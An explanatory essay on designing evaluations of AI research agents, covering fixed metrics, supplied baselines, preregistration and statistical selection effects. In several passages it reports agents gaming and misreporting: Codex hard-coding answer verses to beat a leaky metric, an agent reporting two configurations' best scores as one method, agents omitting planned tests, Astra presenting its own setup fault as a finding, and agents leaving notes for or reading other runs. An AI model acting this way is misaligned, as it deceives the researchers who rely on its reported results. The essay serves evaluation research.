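In the 936-agent experiment, many agents designed the test as well as the method. The largest group of studies concerned continual learning, or training a model on new tasks without losing its ability on old ones. Maier reports a comparison of 125 of these studies with 166 human papers accepted by leading conferences. 11% of the agent studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline, compared with 76% of the human papers. Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a testbed the agent had built, but proposed no solution.

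An agent that builds its own testbed controls the data, the metric and the difficulty. Its finding may hold only on that testbed, and there are no scores from earlier methods to compare with. The 76% also needs some discounting, because conferences prefer papers that report wins, and some of those wins may be over weak baselines. The agents had less reason to claim success, because they got the same credit for negative results as for positive ones.

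Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. According to Maier, this comparison used two AI judges that read only the text. They rated the agents' work about two points higher for experimental rigor on a ten-point scale, but the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Like ResearchArena's manuscript-only reviewer, the judges could assess only how rigorous the experiments sounded.

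The agents founded a journal. According to its records, referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". A journal that relied on them would give authors little reason to disclose weaknesses.

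Running the code made the criticism much more useful. Another agent turned 276 of the referees' objections into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 objections that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Separately, an agent audited its own submission after a warning from the editor and found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

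## Fixing the metric, the baseline or the plan in advance

Checking code and logs finds a bad comparison only after an agent has made it. An evaluator can also remove some of the agent's choices in advance. The main options are to fix the metric, to supply the baselines and restrict what the agent may edit, to score the final result on a measure the agent doesn't control, or to make the agent commit to a plan before it sees any results. Researchers tried all four in 2026.

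### A fixed metric with a loophole

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularized the simplest arrangement, a loop called autoresearch. An agent edits a training script of about 630 lines, trains a small language model for five minutes on one graphics processor, and keeps the edit only if the model's score on held-out data improves. The agent can't change the scoring code, but it can repeat the loop hundreds of times unattended, so even a small gap between what the score measures and what the researcher wants can have large effects.

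Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, used the loop to build part of an app that checks whether people have memorized the Quran. The agent had to write a program that reads a speech-recognition transcript, works out which verses the person recited, divides the transcript among them and rejects recordings that aren't recitation. The metric was

score = detection error + split error + abstention error,

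where 0 is perfect and a program that rejects everything scores 2. Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) and Codex (GPT-5.5) each made three attempts, with at most 30 experiments or one hour per attempt.

At first, the researchers computed the score on the same 258 recordings the agents were working on, and the error report printed the correct verses whenever a program got them wrong. An agent could therefore raise its score by copying the answers into its program. Codex's finished programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, though some of those may have been legitimate constants. They also included a rule that mapped one garbled transcript straight to its answer. Claude's programs contained no verse numbers. Claude stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and refused to add special cases, although the instructions didn't forbid them.

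The researchers then closed the loophole and repeated the experiment. They held back 107 recordings, told the agents they had done so, removed the correct answers from the error report, and gave each attempt its own isolated copy of the files. Codex's programs no longer contained verse numbers.

| Mean of three attempts (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
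| Loophole closed, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Loophole closed, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Loophole closed, held-out recordings, without abstention error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex looks eleven times better than Claude in the top row and half as good in the third. The last two rows differ because one of Codex's three programs missed one recording that was not recitation. Only two of the held-out recordings were of this kind, so the program lost 0.5 points. Without the score component based on those two recordings, Codex's programs did better than Claude's on new recordings, which the researchers had not expected.

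The researchers changed four things at once, so they can't say which one stopped the memorization, and they acknowledge this. Their conclusion still credits "one paragraph of disclosure". To support that claim, they would need an experiment that varied only the disclosure, because hiding the answers had also made memorizing harder and scoring on other recordings had made it useless.

The abstention error also inflates the study's practical claim. The best agent-written program scored 0.079 on held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the pipeline the app's developers had built by hand. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe this as a tenfold improvement, but 0.5 of the 0.760 came from one missed recording. On detection and splitting alone, the scores were 0.079 and about 0.26, roughly a threefold improvement. The researchers also disclose that they picked the best program by its held-out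 score. The program was still good enough to replace the old pipeline in the app.

Even with the metric fixed, information could pass between attempts. One Codex attempt read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, and Claude twice saved notes addressed to "future runs". The researchers threw out the contaminated attempts and restarted with isolated copies.

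### A metric that rewards the wrong thing

Closing loopholes doesn't help if the metric itself is a poor measure of what people need. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe twelve weeks of running similar loops on Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments on two systems. One system gives every book a code of several parts. Books that share the first part belong to the same broad cluster, and books that also share the second part belong to the same smaller one. The metric was

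weighted coherence = 0.5 × *L*1 + 0.3 × *L*2 + 0.2 × *L*3,

where each *L* is the average similarity of the books within clusters at that level.

The agent raised coherence just by allowing more codes. This made the clusters smaller, and books in a smaller cluster tend to be more alike. But many of the deeper clusters held only one book, which doesn't help someone browsing. The researchers limited the number of levels and added criteria for genre purity and cluster size. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, the agent never met all three criteria at once, and it never questioned whether the metric or the targets made sense.

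Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria inherently conflict. They may be right, but repeated failure by one kind of agent is weak evidence that no solution exists, especially when the agent was still optimizing a single number. The agent also had little reason to object, because it couldn't change the evaluation. An evaluator could test whether agents recognize a bad metric by giving them a faulty metric in some runs and a sound one in others, and letting them stop and report a fault in any run.

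The other Amazon system provides some evidence that agents can find and fix problems their metric doesn't reward. Its task was to improve Recall@6, which measures how often a customer's next purchase is among six recommendations. During an unrelated experiment, the agent noticed that about 83% of the catalog had no recommendations, because the system relied on records of books bought together. It built a fallback that used the books' text and extended coverage to nearly the whole catalog. Nobody had asked for this and Recall@6 didn't reward it, but the agent could see statistics that showed the gap. This happened only once, so it doesn't show how often agents would notice such problems.

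Even when a metric is fixed in advance, people can still choose which result to report. The Amazon paper's abstract gives a 1.82-fold improvement in Recall@6 over a hand-tuned baseline, which is the best result from 11 evaluation dates. The average over those dates was 1.63-fold, which appears in the paper but not in the abstract.

Agents given a fixed metric can also search narrowly. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) at Nokia asked agents to improve a system that finds the right repair document for a telecom fault. The agents could change the data, the training method and the model, but they mostly adjusted standard settings such as training length. When the researchers listed other options to broaden the search, agents working alone mainly switched between them instead of writing anything new.

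The best agent-built system ranked a correct document first for 34.3% of queries, compared with 20.0% for a similar human-designed model and 38.0% for the company's best system. The company's system re-ranks its results, generates extra training data and combines several models. No agent tried any of these, even when its documentation described them. Min and colleagues ran only a handful of campaigns and did not compare them with campaigns that had no fixed metric, so the metric may not have caused the agents' narrow search.

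### Supplied baselines and restricted edits

An agent with a fixed metric can still compare its method with a weak baseline, so some evaluators supply the baselines too. *ResearchGym* took the code of five prominent 2025 papers and removed each paper's new method, but kept the datasets, the baselines and the grader. To check that the remaining code was sound, the researchers put each method back and got roughly the published scores. An agent running GPT-5 then attempted each task three times, and beat the strongest baseline on the main sub-task in one of the 15 runs.

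That win depended on how the evaluator combined two metrics. The task was to explain a model's predictions about time series, and the grader scored explanations with two versions of a measure called CPD. The agent scored 0.589 against the baseline's 0.448 on one version, but 0.525 against 0.573 on the other. Averaging the two relative changes gives the reported gain of 11.5%. Requiring a method to beat the baseline on both versions would also be defensible, but it would reduce the number of wins to zero out of 15.

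Supplying a grader didn't prevent selective reporting in an image search task. A Claude Code agent tested one configuration that scored 79.0% at finding text for an image but only 0.1% at finding an image for a text, and another that scored 0.1% and 79.26%, respectively. The agent reported 79.0% and 79.26% as the results of a single method. The researchers caught this while verifying the results and discarded them. Agents can also take advantage of chance variation when they are compared with a supplied baseline, as in the repeated training runs that Owen and Bye found in InnovationEval.

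Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MLS-Bench*, restricted the agents much further in 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning. Each task concerns one component, such as an optimizer or a loss function, and has these rules:

- the agent can edit only the code for that component, while settings shared by all methods, such as the number of training passes, stay within fixed limits;
- at least three human-designed baselines must reproduce their published performance within the same editable code;
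- if the agent can alter the model, it can't exceed a maximum number of parameters;
- the evaluator tests the method in at least three settings, which can be different datasets, environments or model sizes.

The scoring discourages methods that work in only some settings. For each metric, the worst baseline gets 0 and the best gets 0.5. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean across settings. A method that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in three settings would have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, below a baseline that scored 0.5 in all three.

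On a scale of 0 to 100, the best human baselines averaged 42.6. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the five models, which are now fairly old, averaging 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 after up to three tests. Some of this improvement may come from selection, because the agent saw its test scores before choosing which version to submit.

Removing the limit on model size didn't consistently raise average scores, but some agents beat the human baselines just by submitting a larger model. Letting agents edit more of the code made their results worse, because they often changed things unrelated to the task. For these agents, the restrictions prevented mistakes as well as gaming. A stronger model might make better use of the freedom.

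Lyu and colleagues also tested two automated search methods, giving each one its results from only two of three settings. Scores held steady or rose in the two settings but fell in the third. An evaluator who had only those two settings would have missed the drop.

The benchmark inherits some errors from the literature. When the researchers shrink a task to save compute, they require the smaller version to reproduce the published ranking of the baselines. This check is sensible if the ranking is right, but in metric learning, Musgrave and colleagues found that much of the published ranking came from unequal conditions. A benchmark designer applying this rule there could have rejected a fair test because it didn't reproduce that ranking. Baselines built by a separate model, as in Ellington and colleagues' work, would provide a check that doesn't rely on the published ranking.

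### The agent's own measures and an outside score

An evaluator can also let the agent measure progress however it likes, then score the finished product on data the agent has never seen. A bad measure then hurts the agent's own result. For example, an agent that validates its method on examples that are too easy may submit something that fails on the unseen data. Bespoke Labs, which sells AI training data and evaluations, justifies its benchmark AutoResearchExam on related grounds, saying that existing tests may not separate real progress from overfitting to validation scores.

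FrontierML, a benchmark that the company Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, may judge agents by an outside standard that they can't see or influence. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* article, agents have 12 hours and access to powerful graphics processors to develop their own experiments and evaluation metrics, and all five models tested fell below the target. The target implies some outside standard, but neither the target nor the freedom to choose metrics establishes that agents can't see or influence the final score.

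FrontierBioML, an unrelated benchmark from Valen Labs, is a clearer example. According to Toolome's *FrontierBioML* entry, an agent works offline for up to about six hours on one of 25 computational biology problems, such as designing proteins. It submits a program that makes predictions, and the evaluator scores those predictions against held-out experimental data. Valen Labs has not released the held-out answers or the scoring programs, so the agent has to find its own way to estimate how well it is doing.

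One of the MLS-Bench experiments shows what can happen when agents gain this freedom. In the standard version of five language-model tasks, an agent can train a model with 345 million parameters three times. In the freer version, it can spend the compute of the first two runs on up to 20 tests, using models with 51, 124, 199 or 345 million parameters and as much training text as it chooses. The cost of a test is

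compute = number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Two full-size runs use as much compute as 13 runs of the smallest model on the same amount of text. The final score still comes from the full-size model.

Four of the five agents did worse with the extra freedom. GPT-5.4, the only one to improve, used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of its budget and did worse. An idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, so many small tests can be less informative than two full-size runs. The agents could have chosen two full-size runs, so a good planner shouldn't have done worse on average. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the models lacked scientific judgment. Five tasks are too few to measure how much they lacked it, and no human researchers faced the same choice.

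### Registering a plan

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, metrics and analysis plan before seeing the results. Medical researchers have long done this for clinical trials. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for extending it to studies that use AI agents as experimental subjects. These studies offer many of the same choices as studies that agents conduct. As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested in 2,430 ways whether an irrelevant number influences a language model's estimates. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on the model, the wording and other details.

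Computer experiments are cheap to repeat, which makes preregistration easy to game. An agent could secretly try fifty versions, register one that works and run it again, so that the result looks like a successful prediction. The economist John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because cost no longer discourages people from searching for a favorable result. Under the proposed template, researchers are asked to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, though Vaccaro acknowledges that they can lie.

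If an AI agent works in a closed environment that logs every command, an evaluator can check its disclosure against the log. Better still, the evaluator can withhold the final data until the agent has registered its plan.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a preregistration method for studies in which a language model labels the data. The researcher develops the analysis on current models, registers it along with rules for which future models qualify, and then runs it on the first qualifying model to be released. Because that model isn't available when the analysis is registered, the researcher can't tune the prompt to it.

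They tested this on two questions with known answers. AI should have written none of the peer reviews from 2020, and people should eat fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days about half the time. They tried 11 setups on 20 models and looked for setups that produced a false effect. When a setup did, the effect disappeared on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets. They also registered a prediction of their own. Of the seven setups that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on the next.

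On the diet question, a new model may do little more than provide a fresh sample. The researchers counted a false effect whenever at least 53% of answers favored the second day. With 100 pairs of days, a model answering at random would miss that threshold about 69% of the time, close to the observed miss rate of 72.7%. This doesn't count against the method, since preregistration needs fresh data, but it suggests that held-out data would often work as well without the wait for a new model. About a quarter of the false effects appeared again, so one successful repeat isn't proof.

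### A study that departed from its own plan

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) preregistered the plan for the whole study and required the agents to save their own plans before running the experiments. Each agent ran GPT-6.1-Sol and had 12 hours to choose a question about a social problem, study it with public data and write a paper.

Fujimura had registered a plan to report five runs and exclude an earlier pilot. After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura decided to count the pilot as one of the five and cancel the last run, which replaced an unknown result with a known success. The paper reports this as a deviation, but without the registration, readers might never have known that a planned run was missing. The change has little effect on the main finding. All five runs produced a finished paper, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as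 55%. Without the pilot, four out of four would be compatible with a rate as low as 47%. The paper also discloses that Fujimura chose which set of AI reviews to treat as the main one after seeing the other set.

The agents departed from their plans too. One agent studied whether data derived from satellite images help match wetlands with similar water patterns. Its plan included a control with shuffled data and a rule for when a gain would count. The shuffled data changed the result as much as the real data did, but the agent reported the gain in its draft's abstract without applying the rule. In its abstract, another agent led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had given different results.

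A reviewing agent, Claude Opus 5.5, caught both problems because it had the plans and records. The authoring agents corrected their papers, and the wetland paper now states that the satellite data had no established benefit. The plans helped the reviewer detect selective reporting but didn't stop the agents from doing it. The plans also covered only part of what the papers claimed, and the five final papers label 54 of their 83 claims (65%) as exploratory.

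A plan can also commit an agent to a poor question. Outside AI models judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design in 19 of 20 reviews. Fujimura had tried to prevent this by having another model, GPT-6 Astra, criticize the agent's five best ideas before the agent wrote its main plan. The critique cost about $2 per run and changed the comparison or the measurements every time. In the wetland study, for instance, it led the agent to test whether satellite data improved on a strong baseline of terrain and water data. But it never changed which question an agent chose.

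### The arguments for and against constraint

Supporters of constraint argue first that it makes results comparable. If every agent has to improve the same metric against the same baseline, an evaluator can rank hundreds of runs automatically. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents much more freedom and needed an expert to read each paper. Critics can answer that the ranking is only as reliable as the metric, since one recording reversed the order of Claude and Codex in the Quran study. However, the reversal was easy to trace because both agents had the same metric and anyone could recompute its parts. If each agent had invented its own measure of error, there would have been no shared score to break down.

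Constraining agents also makes gaming harder. The verse numbers disappeared when the researchers closed the loophole, and a limit on model size blocked an easy way to beat the MLS-Bench baselines. Agents can still exploit the loopholes that remain, by rerunning experiments or combining results from incompatible configurations, but such gaming is usually easier to detect. A simple program could count the verse numbers in Codex's code, while an auditor needs to know the field to judge whether a metric the agent chose is fair.

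Critics have a stronger case when they argue that constrained tasks don't test an agent's skill at deciding what evidence would settle a question. An agent that measured a personality trait by counting words, as one did for Kirgis and colleagues, could have done well with a metric someone else had chosen. A high score on fixed-metric tasks is therefore weak evidence of this skill. Supporters can reply that open-ended projects don't measure it cleanly either, because a bad paper might be due to poor coding, budgeting or writing. They would rather fix almost everything and free one choice at a time, as the MLS-Bench compute experiment did. This is a good way to find the cause of a failure. But research choices depend on one another, and testing each one separately doesn't show whether an agent can change the question, metric and baseline together, as a surprising result may require.

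The remaining objection is that fixing the metric in advance moves the error into the evaluator's metric. Supporters can point out that this error is public and needs correcting only once, whereas an auditor has to examine each agent's private metric separately. The critics' best answer is that a shared error misleads all the agents in the same way, and better optimizers exploit it more fully. At Amazon, further searching by the agent raised the clusters' scores but made them work worse, until people looked at them. Letting agents choose their own metrics would only partly solve this, because models can also share bad tendencies.

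The case for fixing the metric, baseline or plan in advance is therefore strong when the aim is to compare agents or improve a known product, but much weaker when the aim is to show that an agent can do research by itself. The scientists' conditions in *Into the Unknown* are a compromise. They leave less room for endless optimization than a single number does and still let the agent choose its own evidence, but someone has to judge whether each condition is met.

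### Which design suits which purpose

| Purpose | Suitable design | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a product or a training script | Fixed metric, with the final score on held-out data | The metric may leave out something users need |
| Compare agents' ability to invent methods | Supplied baselines, restricted edits and hidden test settings | The published baselines may be weak |
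| Test whether agents plan experiments well | The agent's own measures, with an outside final score | Some questions have no outcome that an evaluator can score |
| Test a specific claim | A registered plan and data the agent hasn't seen | The plan may ask a poor question |
| Find out whether an agent can do research unaided | An open-ended task, with experts reading the paper and the logs | Reviews are expensive, so there are few runs |

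Evaluators can combine these designs. For example, an agent could explore half of a dataset freely and choose its own metric and baseline. It would then register those choices, and the evaluator would run the analysis once on the other half. The agent would still have to decide what evidence matters, but it couldn't pick its metric by looking at the final result. Using half the data makes the standard error of the final estimate about 41% larger, so this works best when data are plentiful. When the evidence comes from training runs, the evaluator would instead need to do new runs with random seeds that the agent hasn't tried.

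## How these choices change a measured capability

Evaluators use agents' results to estimate how good the agents are at research, so an unfair comparison affects both the paper it appears in and claims about how close AI is to automating research. Fairly simple probability is enough to calculate how large the error can get.

### A weak baseline

TasteVal and InnovationEval both use versions of the same measure, the share of a human gain that an agent's method recovers:

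share recovered = (agent score − baseline) / (human score − baseline).

In both, the evaluator supplies the baseline. In an invented example, a properly tuned baseline scores 50, the human method scores 60 and the agent's method scores 52. The agent has recovered 2 points of the human method's 10-point gain, or 20%.

If the agent instead uses its own untuned baseline, which scores 46, its gain rises from two points to six. It can then divide six by the published human gain of ten points and report a share of 60%. If an evaluator uses the weaker baseline to calculate both the agent's gain and the human gain, the share is 6/14, or 43%, which is still more than double the correct figure of 20%.

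When the same weak baseline appears in both halves,

apparent share = (true share + *δ*) / (1 + *δ*),

where *δ* is the baseline's shortfall divided by the true human gain, here 4/10. A useless method then appears to recover 0.4/1.4, or 29%, while a method that matches the human one stays at 100%. So a weak baseline helps the worst methods most, and makes good and bad agents look more alike.

The choice of zero point affects the measured capability even if every method has been tuned. If zero is set at the score of a trivial predictor, a typical simple baseline from Ellington and colleagues' test would recover almost all of the human gain.

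### The best of several runs

An agent that trains the same method several times and reports the best score can expect a higher score even if the method does nothing. With two runs, the better score is above their midpoint by half the difference between them. If the runs are independent and their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, that difference averages 2*σ*/√π, or about 1.13*σ*, so the expected gain over the method's true average is about 0.56*σ*.

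For more runs, let *Φ*(*x*) be the probability that one *z* is below *x*. All *n* are below *x* with probability *Φ*(*x*)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the highest, and its average is

*e*(*n*) = ∫ *x* · *n* · *φ*(*x*) · *Φ*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*,

where *φ* is the normal density. The integral has no simple form for large *n*, but a computer can evaluate it easily. With a standard deviation of one point and a human gain of ten points, a useless method appears to do this well:

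| Runs | Expected gain of the best run, in standard deviations | Apparent share of the human gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 19% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25% |

Most of the average increase in an agent's best score comes from the first few reruns, but the increase can be larger in a single case. An agent that makes ten runs has a one-in-twenty chance of a best score at least 2.57 points too high, which would look like 26% of the human gain.

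Picking the best score gains less when the scores tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has correlation *ρ*, they share some of their random variation, and the expected gain shrinks to √(1 − *ρ*) × *e*(*n*) × *σ*. For ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain would be 0.77 points instead of 1.54. Taking the best of ten runs for the baseline as well would remove the average advantage, but the comparison would still be noisy.

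The two errors add up, as in this table for a ten-point human gain:

| What the agent reports | Useless method | Method worth half the human gain | Method equal to the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run, proper baseline | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Best of ten runs, proper baseline | 15% | 65% | 115% |
| Average run, baseline four points too low | 29% | 64% | 100% |
| Best of ten runs, baseline four points too low | 40% | 75% | 111% |

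These sizes are realistic. In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye cut one agent's share from 35% to 15% after allowing for reruns and slower training.

### Several metrics and datasets

An agent can also look for a win across many comparisons. If a useless method has a 5% chance of a statistically significant win in each of *k* independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false win is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

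Suppose an agent compares a new method with an equally good baseline, using three metrics on four datasets. If the 12 comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of showing a significant win for the new method by luck, the chance of at least one such win is 46%. If the agent counts any higher number as a win, significant or not, the chance is over 99.9%.

Real comparisons are rarely independent. Two metrics computed from the same predictions usually agree, and all the scores from one trained model depend on how well that training run went. For 12 comparisons with normally distributed scores and the same correlation between every pair, the chance of at least one false win falls as follows:

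| Correlation | Chance of at least one false win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 12% |
| 1 | 5% |

When comparisons are correlated, an agent is less likely to get any false wins but more likely to get several at once. Wins on nine of 12 highly correlated comparisons may therefore be little more evidence than a single win, although a reader could easily mistake them for independent replications.

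### The size of the test set

Measured accuracy also depends on which questions happen to be in the test. For a method with true accuracy *p* on *N* independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). With 1,000 items and an accuracy of 80%, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%.

Testing two methods on the same items reduces the error in the comparison, because the items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the methods are about equally good, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(0.1/1,000), or one percentage point. When the human gain is ten points, the standard error of the share the agent recovered is still 10 percentage points. So a fair comparison on 1,000 items can't reliably distinguish an agent that recovered a tenth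 of the human gain from one that recovered nothing.

### Errors that make an agent look worse

Some ideas, like SDPO, improve a small model less than a large one, so a small test can wrongly reject them. Suppose an idea raises a full-size model's score by five points, half the human gain, but raises the score of the agent's small pilot model by only one. Scores from single runs have a standard deviation of one point. The agent runs the new method and the baseline once each, and continues only if the new method scores at least two points higher.

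The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points. The idea therefore passes with probability

*P*(*z* > (2 − 1)/1.41) ≈ 24%.

The agent would recover an average of 12% of the human gain (0.24 × 50%), even though it had an idea worth 50% in every project. Running the pilot five times would lower the chance of passing to 6%, because the average gain would fall below the threshold more reliably. Extra runs help only if the threshold suits the small model. If the agent continued after any improvement, it would keep the idea 76% of the time with one run of each method and 94% with five, but it would also keep half of its useless ideas.

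An agent that settles for a negative result after a few such pilots loses credit for everything it could have built afterwards, and a grader may give it little credit for what it did build. Suppose its engineering deserves 90 out of 100 and its choice of experiments deserves 20. The arithmetic mean is 55 and the geometric mean is 42, but a grader who rejects any paper with a fatal flaw might give it 20 or less. That grade is right for judging whether the agent can do research alone, but much too low if a person will choose the experiments and the agent will only carry them out.

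Agents can also make these mistakes when they evaluate other models. Epoch AI gave models a set of its regular work tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. Astra reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities instead of a fault in its setup. If a tested model would otherwise have been right 80% of the time, and the failures were spread evenly across models and questions, its measured accuracy would have been 0.78 × 80%, or about 62%.

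### Why the net error is unknown

All of these errors can occur in one project. An agent might drop the five-point idea after a bad pilot, switch to a useless method, run it ten times and report the best result. Its score would be 15% of the human gain, which overstates the method it submitted but understates the idea it dropped. Correcting only for the selection of the best run would lower the score to zero.

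An evaluator who sees only the paper can't tell how large either error is. A reported gain of 1.5 points could come from a typical run of a method that gains 1.5 points on average, or from the best of ten runs of a method that gains nothing. Given all ten scores, the evaluator could average them. A record of the discarded pilots would show which ideas the agent gave up, but someone would still have to test those ideas properly to learn how well they work.

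An evaluator could still rank agents if they all had the same error, but their habits differ, so their errors do too. Suppose one agent's method has a true gain of 1 point and another's has a true gain of 2.5. The first agent reports the best of 20 runs, and the second reports its average. If human researchers gained 10 points, the first agent appears to recover 29% of that gain and the second 25%, so the worse method ranks higher. Strict pilot experiments could also reverse a ranking if they led the more imaginative agent to abandon its best idea.

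Evaluators' own choices can also affect some models' results more than others'. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the statistical model it used to estimate the length of tasks that AI can complete. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and for earlier models by less. The mistake had therefore exaggerated recent progress, although METR had not favored any model.

Outsiders have even less evidence when a company does its research in private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. But without it, readers can't check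 whether METR chose the most convincing interpretation.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count such work as failed, because Epoch would reject or revise it if a person had submitted it. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

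The choice of tasks also affects the average. Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If that task had counted as a sixth category with a score of 100%, Fable's average would have been about 71%. Epoch disclosed the removal, which makes sense if the goal is to find out what remains to be automated. But a benchmark that keeps dropping solved tasks will understate progress.

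*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can evidently differ widely in how they handle less clearly defined work.

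On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An agent that relies on its first attempt may drop a good method because of a bug, or keep a comparison that happens to favor its own method.

The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This matters for any agent that uses its own judgment as a metric. Let *w* be the share of comparisons that its output deserves to win and *f* the share of its losses that it mistakes for wins. If it makes no mistakes in the other direction,

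reported win rate = *w* + *f* × (1 − *w*).

An agent that should win 30% of the time would report winning more than half the time if it mistook 29% of its losses for wins. It would then have little reason to revise its first attempt, so misjudging losses and failing to revise could reinforce each other.

Epoch's results are good evidence against the claim that current models can take over a researcher's job unsupervised. They are weaker evidence about how much a model can speed up a researcher who checks its work, because a draft that meets 82% of the requirements may still save time. How much time it saves depends on whether the other 18% are unmet because of small errors or a bad experimental design.

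### METR's checkable tasks

METR measures the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human working time at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. If *t* is the time a task takes a human and *h* is the horizon, the fitted curve has roughly this form:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

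where *β* sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%.

METR normally runs each task six times, counts all the runs and checks for reward hacking. Counting only the best run would raise the measured success rate considerably. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run on the mixed tasks had an even chance of success, taking the best of six would raise its success rate from 50% to about 66%. The rate would rise to 98% if every run on every task had an independent 50% chance of success, but real runs are far from independent.

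*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested.

The human times serve as a baseline here. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, so is every horizon, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current doubling rate, that is only about four months of progress. Accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, or one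 to two months of progress.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. A remaining risk is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. In that case, growth would be faster than METR's figures suggest.

The checkable tasks therefore support the claim that models are quickly getting better at well-specified engineering. They are much weaker evidence of how well models choose a metric, because METR chose the metric for them. METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work and has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

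In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the human baseline. METR's contractors start with little knowledge of a project, so a task might take them a day when an employee who knows the code would need an hour. The extrapolation may also be wrong. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary research.

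### METR's hard-to-score tasks

METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. This is closer to open-ended research because the model has to decide what to measure. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

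But they are improving. METR rated evaluation designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful to a working researcher. Such ratings are hard to turn into a rate of progress, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish.

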